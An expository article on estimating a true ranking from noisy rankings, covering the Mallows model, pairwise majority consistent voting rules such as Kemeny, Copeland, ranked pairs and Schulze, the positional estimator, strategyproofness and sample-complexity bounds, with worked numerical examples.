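# Positional estimators and pairwise majority consistent rules for aggregating noisy rankings

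## What does it mean to estimate a hidden ranking from noisy ones?

Rank aggregation is the problem of combining several rankings of the same alternatives into one. The alternatives may be job candidates, search results, or policies a government could adopt, and the rankings may come from voters, judges or paid raters, who rarely agree completely. Sometimes we have reason to think that a correct order exists and that each person's ranking is an imperfect attempt at it. Aggregation then becomes the statistical problem of estimating the correct order of m alternatives from n imperfect rankings.

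One simple method compares every pair of alternatives, puts the majority's choice first in each pair, and builds an overall order from the results. A rule is pairwise majority consistent (PM-c) if it returns this order whenever the majorities are consistent with a single order. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) introduced the term in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* The positional estimator belongs to a family that Fotakis, Kalavasis and Stavropoulos (2020) study in *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings*, using rankings that leave out some alternatives.

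### Combining tastes, or estimating a truth

Many people who write about voting do not believe there is a correct order. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, calls their view "relativist". They hold that voters differ because their preferences and values differ, so a voting rule should strike a fair compromise. On the "rationalist" view, voters differ because some of them misjudge the merits of the alternatives, so a voting rule should find the order most likely to be right. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, make the same distinction and think the rationalist view is especially sensible for tasks such as selecting documents.

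The two positions lead to different tests of a rule. Someone looking for a compromise takes the axiomatic approach, listing conditions that a fair rule should meet and checking rules against them. One such condition is that if every voter prefers a to b, the group ranking should too. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, no rule can satisfy five conditions that each look reasonable. Someone looking for the truth needs a model of how voters make mistakes, and then checks how often a rule recovers the true ranking despite them. Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, describe the approaches as competing. Young partly disagrees, since under suitable conditions both lead to the same method.

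The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* points out that a voter may use a ballot to express a personal preference or a judgement about how good the candidates are. The ballot alone doesn't show which reading applies. That depends on whether the voters share an objective. Young's examples are a jury, where the defendant either committed the crime or did not, and the board of the US Federal Reserve, whose members may all want the highest long-run growth and still disagree about whether to raise interest rates.

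The rationalist idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political philosopher who published an essay on majority decisions in 1785. According to Young's (1990) *Condorcet's theory of voting*, Condorcet believed that one choice is objectively best for society, another is second-best, and so on, but that voters sometimes misperceive the order. Suppose a hundred voters choose between two alternatives, and each voter has a 60% chance of being right. If 55 vote for a and 45 for b, that split is (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58, times more probable when a is the better choice than when b is, so the majority's choice is the better guess.

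Condorcet's jury theorem extends this to groups of any size. If every voter has the same chance p > 1/2 of being right and voters err independently, a majority is more reliable than any single voter, and its chance of being right tends to 1 as the group grows. Both conditions matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that if p is below 1/2, the result reverses, and the majority in a large group is almost certainly wrong.

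### Rankings, distances and majorities

When there are m ≥ 3 alternatives, each voter ranks all of them without ties, so there are m! possible rankings. A profile is the collection of n rankings that a rule takes as input. Each ranking in a profile is called a sample or a vote.

The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of alternatives that they put in opposite order. For example, the rankings a b c and c a b both put a before b, but they order a and c differently, and also b and c, so their distance is 2. The distance is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring alternatives that turns one ranking into the other. For m alternatives, it ranges from 0, for identical rankings, to m(m − 1)/2, for a ranking and its reverse.

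A pairwise majority compares two candidates using every voter's ranking. The encyclopedia's article on voting methods has an example with 21 voters and four candidates. Three voters rank them a b c d, five a c b d, seven b d c a, and six c b d a. Here c beats a by 13 to 8, b by 11 to 10, and d by 14 to 7. Then b beats a by 13 to 8 and d by 21 to 0, and d beats a by 13 to 8. The majority graph has an arrow from the winner to the loser of each contest. All its arrows here fit the order c b d a, so any PM-c rule must return that order.

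They do not always fit. Three voters are enough to break the method:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a b c |
| 2 | b c a |
| 3 | c a b |

Voters 1 and 3 rank a above b, voters 1 and 2 rank b above c, and voters 2 and 3 rank c above a. Each pairwise contest is decided 2 to 1, and together the results form a majority cycle, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. This is also known as Condorcet's paradox.

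Condorcet treated the cycle as one more estimation problem. In one of the essay's examples, sixty voters prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. If the true ranking is a b c, then 33 + 42 + 25 = 100 of the 180 pairwise judgements are correct. If it is b c a, then 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 are correct, more than under any other ranking. If each voter judges each pair correctly with probability p, independently of the other pairs, the votes are (p/(1 − p))^4 times as probable under b c a as under a b c, or about five times at p = 0.6. Condorcet's recipe for three alternatives gives the same ranking by ignoring the weakest majority in the cycle, here the 33 to 27 for a over b.

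Condorcet's argument was flawed for four or more alternatives, and little progress was made for nearly two centuries. In 1959 John Kemeny proposed, on axiomatic grounds, choosing the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the votes. Young showed in 1988 that this rule also solves Condorcet's problem, because it gives the maximum likelihood ranking for any number of alternatives.

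### The Mallows model, defined twice

Condorcet's assumption about errors has become a standard probability distribution over rankings. It carries the name of Colin Mallows, a statistician who described it in 1957. Write σ* for the true ranking, σ for a sample and d(σ, σ*) for the Kendall tau distance between them. The Mallows model gives σ the probability

Pr[σ | σ*] = φ^d(σ, σ*) / Z,

where φ lies between 0 and 1 and Z is the constant that makes the m! probabilities add up to 1. Each further pair in the wrong order multiplies the probability by φ. As φ approaches 0 nearly every sample equals the true ranking, and at φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely and the samples carry no information. Fotakis and colleagues write the same model with φ = e^(−β), so a large β means little noise.

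The constant has a compact form, which Lu and Boutilier (2014), in *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data*, give as

Z = 1 · (1 + φ) · (1 + φ + φ²) ⋯ (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1)).

The formula for Z can be derived by building a ranking one alternative at a time, inserting them in their true order. The i-th alternative can go at the bottom of the list so far, which reverses no pairs, or one place up, which reverses one pair, and so on to the top, which reverses i − 1 pairs. Every ranking arises from exactly one series of such choices, so the sum of φ^d over all rankings is a product with one factor for each insertion. Z depends on m and φ but not on the true ranking.

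The other definition is a procedure in which a judge who cannot see the true ranking compares every pair of alternatives, getting each comparison right with probability p > 1/2, independently of the rest. The judge reports the resulting ranking if the comparisons form one, and otherwise discards them all and starts again.

These definitions describe one distribution. For a single round to produce a ranking σ at distance d from the truth, exactly d comparisons must go wrong and the other M − d must go right, where M = m(m − 1)/2. The probability of that is

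p^(M−d) · (1 − p)^d = p^M · ((1 − p)/p)^d.

The factor p^M is the same for every ranking, and discarding rounds that produce a cycle and starting again scales every ranking's probability up by the same factor. The probability of a ranking is therefore proportional to ((1 − p)/p)^d, which is the Mallows formula with φ = (1 − p)/p. Conversely, a judge in a Mallows model with noise φ gets a single comparison right with probability p = 1/(1 + φ).

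A round is kept with probability p^M · Z, which shrinks quickly as the number of alternatives grows. With ten alternatives and φ = 1/2, only about one round in 280,000 is free of cycles. The procedure is useful for explaining the model, but Lu and Boutilier generate samples by random insertion instead.

Condorcet's own version has no restart, so a voter's judgements can be cyclic. Conitzer and Sandholm remark that this does not affect maximum likelihood estimation. Restarting divides the probability of a vote by a constant that is the same for every possible true ranking, so it does not change how the rankings compare. This does not establish whether real voters or raters make errors of this kind.

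### Three alternatives in full

Let the true ranking be a b c and let φ = 1/2, which corresponds to a judge who gets a single comparison right two times in three. Then Z = 1 × 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625, and the six possible samples have these probabilities:

| Sample | Pairs in the wrong order | Distance d | φ^d | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b c | none | 0 | 1 | 8/21 ≈ 0.381 |
| a c b | b, c | 1 | 0.5 | 4/21 ≈ 0.190 |
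| b a c | a, b | 1 | 0.5 | 4/21 ≈ 0.190 |
| b c a | a, b and a, c | 2 | 0.25 | 2/21 ≈ 0.095 |
| c a b | a, c and b, c | 2 | 0.25 | 2/21 ≈ 0.095 |
| c b a | all three | 3 | 0.125 | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 |

The true ranking, a b c, is the most likely sample, yet it turns up less than 40% of the time. A sample is more likely to put any given pair in the right order. The samples with a above b are a b c, a c b and c a b, and their probabilities add up to 14/21, or 2/3. The probability that b is above c is also 2/3. The samples with a above c are a b c, a c b and b a c, and their probabilities add up to 16/21, or about 0.76.

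The judge compares a with c no more accurately than a with b, so the extra accuracy must come from the restarts. If the judge has wrongly put c above a, a cycle appears when the other two comparisons are both right, which happens 4/9 of the time. If the judge has correctly put a above c, a cycle appears only when the other two are both wrong, which happens 1/9 of the time. Restarting therefore discards a much larger share of the wrong answers about a and c than of the right ones. For a and b the two rates are both 2/9, so the chance of ranking them correctly stays at 2/3. Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, warns that in more general models of the same type, the chance of a correct single comparison is not the chance that the pair ends up in the right order in the finished ranking.

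Pairs further apart in the true ranking are easier to order correctly, so neighbours are the hardest. With noise φ, a sample puts two neighbours in the right order with probability 1/(1 + φ), however many other alternatives there are, because swapping them in any sample changes its distance from the true ranking by exactly one.

With three samples instead of one, the pairwise majorities give the ranking a b c with probability 4544/9261, about 49%, compared with 38% for a single sample. They form a cycle about 3% of the time. The worst alternative, c, comes first in a single sample one time in seven, and beats both a and b by majority in three samples about 7% of the time. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) analyses how this last probability changes as the number of voters grows, including a worked case with φ = 1/2, and presents the result as a generalisation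 of Condorcet's jury theorem.

### Three standards for an estimator

Researchers judge rules for this problem by three standards.

A rule is a *maximum likelihood estimator* if it always returns a ranking under which the observed profile is most probable. This ranking is the best guess from that profile, but it can still usually be wrong. Given one sample from the example above, the maximum likelihood ranking is the sample itself, which is correct 38% of the time. The best guess also depends on the noise model, so different assumptions about how voters err generally lead to different rankings.

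The *sample complexity* of a rule is the smallest number n of sampled rankings at which it returns the true ranking with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever ranking is the true one. Unlike maximum likelihood, this measure gives each rule a number, which Caragiannis and colleagues point out translates directly into time and money in crowdsourcing.

Caragiannis and colleagues construct a noise model in which another rule needs fewer samples than the maximum likelihood rule. Picking the most likely ranking maximises the chance of success averaged over all possible true rankings, whereas sample complexity depends on the true ranking that is hardest to recover. If some true rankings are harder to recover than others under a noise model, a rule can do slightly worse than maximum likelihood on average but better in the worst case.

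A rule is *accurate in the limit* if its chance of returning the true ranking tends to 1 as n grows. A rule can meet this standard and still need an impractically large number of samples. Because the standard is weak, one can require it under many noise models at once. Caragiannis and colleagues treat it as a normative requirement on voting rules and look for rules that satisfy it across families of noise models.

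## How does the positional estimator work, and which rules are pairwise majority consistent?

The positional estimator ranks alternatives by counting defeats. For each alternative it counts how many others beat or tie it in a pairwise majority, and the alternative with the smallest count goes first. Fotakis and colleagues designed it for samples that may leave some alternatives out, so it compares two alternatives using only the samples that rank both. The steps are:

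1. Start a counter at 0 for every alternative.
2. For each alternative i and each other alternative j, find the samples that rank both, and count how many put j above i.
3. If at least half of them do, add 1 to i's counter.
4. Sort the alternatives by their counters, smallest first.
5. Put alternatives with equal counters in random order.

The procedure checks each pair in both directions, so when i and j tie, both counters go up.

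Take four samples of four alternatives: a b c d, b a c d, a c b d and c b d a. Three of them put a above c and three put a above d, so a beats both. Two samples put a above b and two put b above a, so that pair ties, and so do b and c. All four samples put b and c above d. The counters come out like this:

| Alternative | Beaten by | Tied with | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | b | 1 |
| b | none | a, c | 2 |
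| c | a | b | 2 |
| d | a, b, c | none | 3 |

The estimator puts a first and d last and orders b and c at random, so it returns a b c d half the time and a c b d the other half.

### Copeland's method, apart from ties

Copeland's method ranks alternatives by how many others each one beats, with the most wins first. It is named after a 1951 work by Arthur Copeland, though *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) also credits Ramon Llull, who wrote in 1275. The positional estimator sorts alternatives in the same order by counting the rivals that beat or tie each one and putting the smallest counter first. Each alternative has m − 1 rivals, so its counter equals m − 1 minus its number of wins.

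Versions of Copeland's method differ in how they treat ties. *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms* (2021) gives an alternative 1 point for each win and α points for each tie, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The positional estimator corresponds to α = 0, so a tie counts the same as a loss. Conitzer and Sandholm subtract losses from wins, as do Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026) in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*. Subtracting losses gives the same order as α = 1/2.

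The choice matters in the example. Wins minus losses gives a = 2, b = 1, c = 0 and d = −3, so the ranking is always a b c d. The positional estimator gives b and c equal counters, even though b never lost and c lost to a, because b's extra tie counts as much as c's defeat. If the samples are complete rankings and n is odd, no pair can tie, so all these versions agree.

Fotakis and colleagues call the counter an alternative's "pairwise majority position", its place in the order that the majorities produce. The word "positional" is misleading because the alternative's positions in the individual samples play no direct part. In the example, the average positions of a, b, c and d are 2, 2, 2.25 and 3.75. Sorting by average position, as Borda's rule does, would therefore tie a with b, while the positional estimator puts a first. Average positions are also not comparable when samples have different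 lengths, since second place out of two means something different from second place out of twenty. Positional scoring rules such as Borda and plurality belong to a different family, which overlaps with what Caragiannis and colleagues call position-dominance consistent rules.

### What pairwise majority consistency requires

The majority graph of a profile is complete if no pair ties. If it also has no cycles, exactly one ranking agrees with all its arrows. Consider a walk that starts at any alternative and repeatedly moves to one that beats the current one. Without cycles, the walk can't revisit an alternative, so it must stop at one that no other alternative beats. With no ties, that alternative beats all the others and has to come first. Removing it leaves a smaller graph that is also complete and free of cycles, so the same argument fixes second place, and then the rest.

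Caragiannis and colleagues say that such a graph reduces to the ranking σ. A rule is PM-c if it returns σ whenever this happens, with probability 1 if the rule is randomized. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, calls the same condition majority-consistency and notes that it does not constrain the output for any other profile.

This makes the condition fairly weak. In the four-sample example, a and b tie, so the majority graph is incomplete and a PM-c rule may return any ranking, even one that puts d first, although every sample ranks d below b and c. A rule that returns the majority ranking when there is one, and alphabetical order otherwise, is PM-c. The condition is still useful for estimation because, with enough samples from a Mallows model, the majority graph probably reduces to the true ranking, and then every PM-c rule returns it.

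### Five rules that satisfy the condition

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that five established rules are pairwise majority consistent (PM-c). Suppose the majority graph reduces to the ranking a₁ a₂ … aₘ, so each alternative beats all those after it.

Copeland's method is the easiest case. Alternative aᵢ beats exactly m − i others, so the scores are distinct, running from m − 1 down to 0, and sorting by score gives the majority ranking. The positional estimator's counters are also distinct, running from 0 up to m − 1, so it has no ties to break and is PM-c for the same reason.

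The Kemeny ranking, the one closest to the samples in total Kendall tau distance, is NP-hard to find in general. Define the margin of a pairwise majority as the winner's votes minus the loser's. For each pair, a ranking that agrees with the majority disagrees with the samples in the minority. A ranking that reverses the majority disagrees with the samples in the majority, and there are more of those by exactly the margin. Adding over all pairs gives

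total distance = sum of all minority sizes + sum of the margins that the ranking reverses.

The sum of the minority sizes is the same for every ranking, so the Kemeny rule minimises the sum of the reversed margins. The majority ranking reverses no margins, and every other ranking reverses at least one positive margin, so the Kemeny rule returns the majority ranking.

The Slater rule ignores the margins and chooses the ranking that reverses the fewest pairwise majorities. Again, the majority ranking scores 0 and every other ranking scores at least 1.

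Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, lists every ordered pair (a, b) by the number of samples that put a above b, largest first. It then goes down the list and locks in each pair, skipping any that would form a cycle with those already locked in. Every winning direction has the support of more than half the samples, so all the winning directions come before the losing ones. If the graph has no cycles, the method locks in all the winning directions, and they determine the whole ranking.

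Schulze's method compares alternatives a and b by the paths between them. A path from a to b is a sequence of alternatives that starts at a and ends at b, and it is as strong as its weakest link. For complete rankings, the strength of a link can be the number of samples that rank its first alternative above its second. The method places a above b if the strongest path from a to b is stronger than the strongest path from b to a. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, proves that this relation is transitive, so it never contains a cycle, even when the majority preferences do. By Schulze's count, more than 200 organisations with over four million members used the method in October 2026.

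Schulze's method is PM-c. If a comes before b in the majority ranking, more than n/2 samples support the direct link from a to b, so the strongest path from a to b has strength above n/2. Any path from b to a must include a step from a lower alternative in the majority ranking to a higher one. Fewer than n/2 samples support that step, so the path has strength below n/2. The method therefore puts a above b.

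### When the majorities form a cycle

In their introduction, Fotakis and colleagues say the positional estimator ranks i before any alternative that a majority of samples place after i. This is true when the majority graph reduces to a ranking. No rule can do this in general, because the majority graph can contain a cycle, and no ranking agrees with every arrow in a cycle.

Suppose that a beats b and c, b beats c and d, c beats d, and d beats a. The three samples a b c d, b c d a and d a b c produce these results. Only d beats a, and only a beats b, so their counters are both 1. Alternative c loses to a and b, while d loses to b and c, so their counters are both 2. The estimator places a and b in random order, followed by c and d in random order. It returns a b c d, b a c d, a b d c or b a d c, each with probability 1/4.

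All four rankings put d below a, although d beat a, because the estimator compares only their numbers of defeats, one for a and two for d. Random tie-breaking also puts b above a half the time, although a beat b, and d above c half the time, although c beat d. The ranking a b c d is the only one that reverses just one majority, which is the fewest possible here.

The other PM-c rules can choose differently, and some of them use the sizes of the majorities. Aazami and Bray (2025), in *p-orderings*, work through an election with these winners, where a beats c by 11 votes, c beats d by 9, d beats a by 7, b beats c by 5, b beats d by 3, and a beats b by 1.

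A profile with these margins needs at most 33 voters. One voter ranks a b c d, and the rest are added in pairs, a technique that McGarvey published in 1953. For example, d a b c and c b d a agree that d is above a and disagree about every other pair, so adding both voters raises d's margin over a by 2 and leaves the other margins unchanged. Sixteen such pairs, each adjusting one margin, complete the profile.

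The Kemeny rule returns a b c d here, because that ranking reverses only d's win over a, at a cost of 7. Suppose three more voters rank d a b c and another three rank c b d a. The margin of d over a rises to 13, so a b c d now costs 13. The Kemeny rule switches to b d a c, which puts d above a. This ranking reverses c's win over d and a's win over b, so it costs 9 + 1 = 10, the lowest cost of any ranking. The winner of each pair stays the same, so the positional estimator's counters don't change.

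| Rule | d beats a by 7 | d beats a by 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Positional estimator | a b c d, b a c d, a b d c or b a d c | the same four |
| Slater | a b c d | a b c d |
| Kemeny | a b c d | b d a c |
| Ranked pairs | a b c d | b d a c |
| Schulze | b a c d | b d a c |

With the original margins, ranked pairs locks in a over c and c over d, then skips d over a because it would close a cycle. The remaining results are consistent and give the ranking a b c d. Schulze's method puts b first. Every path to b is very weak because it has to use a's one-vote win over b or a link that b won. The path from b to a through c and d is stronger, since its weakest link is b's five-vote win over c. When d's margin over a grows to 13, ranked pairs locks in that result first and skips c over d and a over b.

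Aazami and Bray show that Slater, Kemeny and ranked pairs belong to one family. For a number p > 0, the rule raises each margin that a ranking reverses to the power p and picks the ranking with the smallest sum. As p approaches 0, every reversed margin counts as 1, which gives the Slater rule. At p = 1, the sum is the Kemeny cost. When p is large enough, each margin outweighs all the smaller ones together, which gives ranked pairs if no two margins are equal. If the majority graph reduces to a ranking, only that ranking has a sum of 0, so every rule in the family is PM-c. In the example with a margin of 13, the answer changes from a b c d to b d a c at p ≈ 0.62.

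When every margin is different and none is 0, each alternative in a ranking from this family beats the one directly below it. If it didn't, swapping the two neighbours would remove one reversed margin and change nothing else. Only five of the 24 possible rankings in the example have this property, and the positional estimator returns one of the five a quarter of the time. The ranking b a c d, which Schulze's method returns in the first version of the example, is not one of the five.

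None of this shows which rule is the best estimator. The Kemeny ranking has the highest likelihood under the Mallows model, so the sizes of the majorities carry information about the true ranking. *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set* (2026) describes a procedure, related to Condorcet's recipe for cycles, that repeatedly eliminates weaker pairwise results and finds the same winners as Schulze's strongest paths.

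### Condorcet winners and repeated removal

A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other in pairwise majorities. A profile can have at most one. If the majority graph reduces to a ranking, its first alternative is a Condorcet winner, its second beats every alternative except the first, and so on. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (2026) notes that a profile with a Condorcet winner can still contain a majority cycle. If a new alternative x is added at the top of all three rankings in Condorcet's paradox, x is a Condorcet winner, but a, b and c still form a cycle.

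A rule that returns a single alternative is Condorcet-consistent if it returns the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The PM-c condition applies to rules that return a whole ranking. On the profile with x, it places no constraint on the ranking, so x need not come first. The positional estimator puts x first because a Condorcet winner always has a counter of 0 and every other alternative has lost at least once.

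Caragiannis and colleagues point out that any Condorcet-consistent method can be turned into a PM-c rule. The new rule puts the method's winner first, deletes that alternative from every sample, and applies the method again to find second place, continuing until no alternatives are left. If the majority graph reduces to the ranking a₁, a₂, …, aₘ, the method first picks a₁, the Condorcet winner. Deleting a₁ doesn't change how any sample orders the remaining alternatives, so a₂ becomes the Condorcet winner, and repeating the process returns the majority ranking.

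This works even for plurality, which counts only first places and is not PM-c. In the election with 21 voters where the majority ranking is c b d a, plurality puts a first, with 8 first places against 7 for b and 6 for c. *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms* defines a modified version that picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the scoring rule. With plurality as the scoring rule, applying this version repeatedly and removing the winner each time gives c b d a.

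Repeated removal and sorting by score can turn the same method into different PM-c rules. In the four-alternative cycle, a and b tie under Copeland's method with two wins each. Suppose the method breaks ties at random. If it removes a first, the rest follow in the order b c d. If it removes b first, the other three form a cycle with one win each, and any of them can come next. Repeated removal therefore ranks d above a one time in three, while sorting by Copeland scores never does.

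### Voters who misreport

The Mallows model assumes that a sample is an honest attempt at the true ranking, but PM-c rules can give voters a reason to report something else. Lederer assumes that voters want the output to be as close as possible to their own ranking in Kendall tau distance. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can bring the output closer to their own ranking by submitting a different one. Lederer proves that with four or more alternatives and enough voters, no PM-c rule is strategyproof.

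The proof uses two profiles of nine voters that differ only in voter 3's ranking, which is d b a c in one and d b c a in the other. Both majority graphs contain cycles, so the PM-c condition doesn't directly determine the output for either profile. But each profile has five neighbouring profiles, which differ from it in one vote and whose majority graphs reduce to rankings. A PM-c rule must output those rankings. If the rule is also strategyproof, none of the five voters can gain by changing their vote to produce the neighbouring profile, which limits how far the original output can be from each of their rankings. Only a d c b meets these limits for the first profile, and only d c b a for the second.

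If voter 3's true ranking is d b a c, reporting it honestly gives the output a d c b, which is at distance 3 from the true ranking. Reporting d b c a instead gives d c b a, at distance 2, so misreporting helps and the rule isn't strategyproof. With three or fewer alternatives, however, the Kemeny rule with suitable tie-breaking is both PM-c and strategyproof.

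## How many complete rankings does a majority rule need, and can any rule need fewer?

The number of complete rankings that a PM-c rule needs from a Mallows model grows only logarithmically with the number of alternatives, m. Caragiannis and colleagues proved this for a fixed noise level φ, and proved that no rule can succeed with a number of samples of lower order. The number needed depends heavily on φ, and the logarithmic growth depends on φ staying fixed as m increases.

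A PM-c rule returns the true ranking σ* if the majority orders every pair of alternatives correctly. The proof of the upper bound therefore bounds the chance of a wrong majority for one pair, then adds these bounds over all pairs.

### How often a sample gets one pair right

Suppose a is above b in σ*, and let q be the probability that a sampled ranking also has a above b. The majority gap δ = q − (1 − q) is the average lead per sample of the right order over the wrong one. The proof needs a lower bound on δ that holds for every pair.

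Caragiannis and colleagues get one by matching each ranking σ that places a above b with the ranking that swaps a and b and leaves every other alternative in place. This matches each ranking that orders a and b correctly with exactly one that orders them incorrectly.

The partner is always further from σ* than σ is. The pair a, b goes from right to wrong, which adds 1 to the distance. The only other pairs that change are those joining a or b to some alternative c that stands between them in σ. There are two cases:

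- If c also stands between a and b in σ*, both of its pairs were right and both become wrong, which adds 2.
- If c belongs above both or below both, one of its pairs was right and the other wrong. The swap exchanges them, so the distance stays the same.

The partner is therefore at least one step further away, and its probability is at most φ times that of σ. Adding this up over all the rankings with a above b gives 1 − q ≤ φq, so

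q ≥ 1/(1 + φ) and δ ≥ (1 − φ)/(1 + φ).

Both bounds are exact if a and b are neighbours in σ*, and neither depends on m. At φ = 1/2, they are q = 2/3 and δ = 1/3.

For pairs any distance apart, Mao and Wu (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Permutations*, quote an exact formula from Mallows's original paper. If a stands d places above b in σ*, then

q = (d + 1)/(1 − φ^(d+1)) − d/(1 − φ^d).

At φ = 1/2 this gives 0.67 and 0.76 for alternatives one and two places apart, as found earlier, and about 0.84 and 0.89 for three and four places.

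### From one pair to the whole ranking

Score each sample +1 if it has the pair right and −1 if it has it wrong. The majority is right when the n scores add up to more than 0. Their average should be near δ, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent numbers strays from its mean, gives

Pr[the majority is wrong or tied] ≤ e^(−nδ²/2).

Caragiannis and colleagues give the bound 2e^(−2δ²n) at this step, which is too strong. That exponent is correct for numbers in an interval of length 1, but scores of +1 and −1 span a length of 2, which divides the exponent by four. At δ = 1/3 and n = 101, the printed expression is below 10^(−9), while the exact chance of a wrong majority is about 3 × 10^(−4). The corrected bound is 0.0037, which is above the exact value.

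There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The chance that at least one of them goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, a step known as the union bound. It holds even though the pairs are not independent of each other. Every pair has a gap of at least (1 − φ)/(1 + φ), so the total is at most ε when

n ≥ 2 · ((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))² · ln(m(m − 1)/(2ε)).

For fixed φ, the right-hand side is of order ln(m/ε), and the correction to the exponent changes only the constant. Mao and Wu point out that the number of alternatives matters only because more pairs could be ordered wrongly, not because any single pair becomes harder to order. The probability of each error shrinks exponentially with n.

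For m = 10 alternatives, φ = 1/2 and ε = 0.05, there are 45 pairs and the bound is 18 · ln 900 ≈ 122.4, so 123 samples are enough for any PM-c rule. Doubling the number of alternatives adds about 25 samples, and cutting ε from 0.05 to 0.005 adds about 41.

Chernoff's bound is a little sharper because it uses the probability q and not just the range of the scores. The chance of a wrong or tied majority is at most (2√(q(1 − q)))^n, which for neighbours equals (2√φ/(1 + φ))^n. At φ = 1/2 that is about 0.943^n, and 116 samples are enough.

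Much of the remaining slack comes from treating all 45 pairs as neighbours, when only nine are. With 55 samples, the exact binomial probability of a wrong majority is 0.53% for each neighbouring pair, and the other 36 pairs together add about 0.01%. The total is 4.8%, so 55 samples are enough. With 56 samples the total rises to about 6.5%, because an even number of votes can tie and a tie counts as a failure.

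### A lower bound for every rule

Caragiannis and colleagues show that no rule needs far fewer samples than a majority rule, by comparing a true ranking with the rankings closest to it.

Let σ be any ranking. There are m − 1 rankings at distance 1 from it, each obtained by swapping two adjacent alternatives. Let σ′ be one of these. A sample's distances from σ and σ′ differ by 1, so the sample is at most 1/φ times as probable under σ′ as under σ. A profile of n samples is therefore at most (1/φ)^n times as probable.

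Now suppose a rule returns the true ranking with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever ranking that is. When σ′ is true, the rule returns σ′ with probability at least 1 − ε. When σ is true, the same profiles still turn up with at least φ^n times their former probability, so the rule wrongly returns σ′ with probability at least φ^n(1 − ε). There are m − 1 such mistakes, and a rule can make only one of them at a time, so their probabilities add up:

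(m − 1) · φ^n · (1 − ε) ≤ ε.

Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln((m − 1)(1 − ε)/ε) / ln(1/φ),

which is again of order ln(m/ε) for fixed φ and for ε up to 1/2. The argument covers randomised rules and rules that know φ. In the example with ten alternatives, 2^n must be at least 171, so every rule needs at least 8 samples.

### Why the Kemeny rule is optimal

Between 8 and 55, one rule could still need fewer samples than another. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that, under the Mallows model, no rule needs fewer samples than the Kemeny rule with ties broken uniformly at random.

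The proof starts by summing a rule's probability of success over all m! possible true rankings. Each profile contributes its probability under the ranking that the rule returns for it. That contribution is largest if the rule returns the ranking that makes the profile most probable, and under the Mallows model this is a Kemeny ranking. Therefore, no rule can have a higher total than the Kemeny rule.

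Sample complexity depends on the worst case, though, and a rule with a high total could still often miss a particular true ranking. With random tie-breaking, the Kemeny rule treats all alternatives alike, as the Mallows model does, so renaming the alternatives turns any true ranking into any other without changing the chance of success. The rule therefore does equally well on every true ranking, and its worst case equals its average. No other rule has a higher average, so none has a higher worst case.

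How a majority rule breaks ties affects its worst-case accuracy. With two alternatives and two samples at φ = 1/2, both samples are right with probability 4/9, they disagree with probability 4/9, and both are wrong with probability 1/9. If the rule breaks ties at random, it succeeds 2/3 of the time, which is no better than with a single sample. If it breaks ties alphabetically, it succeeds 8/9 of the time when the truth is a b and only 4/9 of the time when the truth is b a, which still averages 2/3.

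In other noise models, the maximum likelihood rule can lose. The example that Caragiannis and colleagues construct has three possible truths, four possible observations and a single sample:

| Truth | Observation 1 | Observation 2 | Observation 3 | Observation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| B | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The most likely truth is C after observations 1, 2 and 3, and B after observation 4. The maximum likelihood rule never answers A, so it always fails if A is true. Another rule could answer A after observation 3 and otherwise do the same. It would succeed with probability 1/5 if A is true and 1/2 if B or C is true. Its success probabilities sum to 1.2, against 1.25 for maximum likelihood, but its worst case is 1/5 instead of 0. If a rule must be right with probability at least 1/5 whatever the truth, one sample is enough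 for this rule but not for maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood does worse here because A is never the most likely truth, whereas in a Mallows model every ranking is the most likely truth after some observation.

### How the number grows with the noise

As φ approaches 1, votes become almost random and every rule needs more of them. With φ = e^(−β), ln(1/φ) equals β, and 1 − φ is close to β when β is small. The upper bound above therefore grows as 1/β², but the lower bound grows only as 1/β. At β = 0.01, the two differ by a factor of at least 100. Fotakis and colleagues, whose results also cover incomplete samples, have the same gap. Their upper bound scales as ln(m/ε)/(1 − e^(−β))² and their lower bound as ln(m/ε)/β.

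*Optimal Learning for Mallows Block Model* (Busa-Fekete, Fotakis and colleagues, 2019) states that a number of samples of order (1/γ) · ln(m/ε) is enough when φ is at most 1 − γ, but its proof gives a factor of 1/γ² instead of 1/γ, because the tail bound has the square of the majority gap in its exponent. The paper's lower bound of order ln m uses φ = 1/2, so it doesn't show how many samples are needed when φ is near 1.

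For fixed m, Mao and Wu prove that the best possible number of samples is of order 1/(1 − φ)² as φ approaches 1. With fewer samples than a certain multiple of 1/(1 − φ)², every estimator fails with probability at least 1/8 for some true ranking. This rules out a sample count of order 1/γ. They leave open how the multiple depends on m, so the result doesn't establish that the noise factor multiplies the logarithm.

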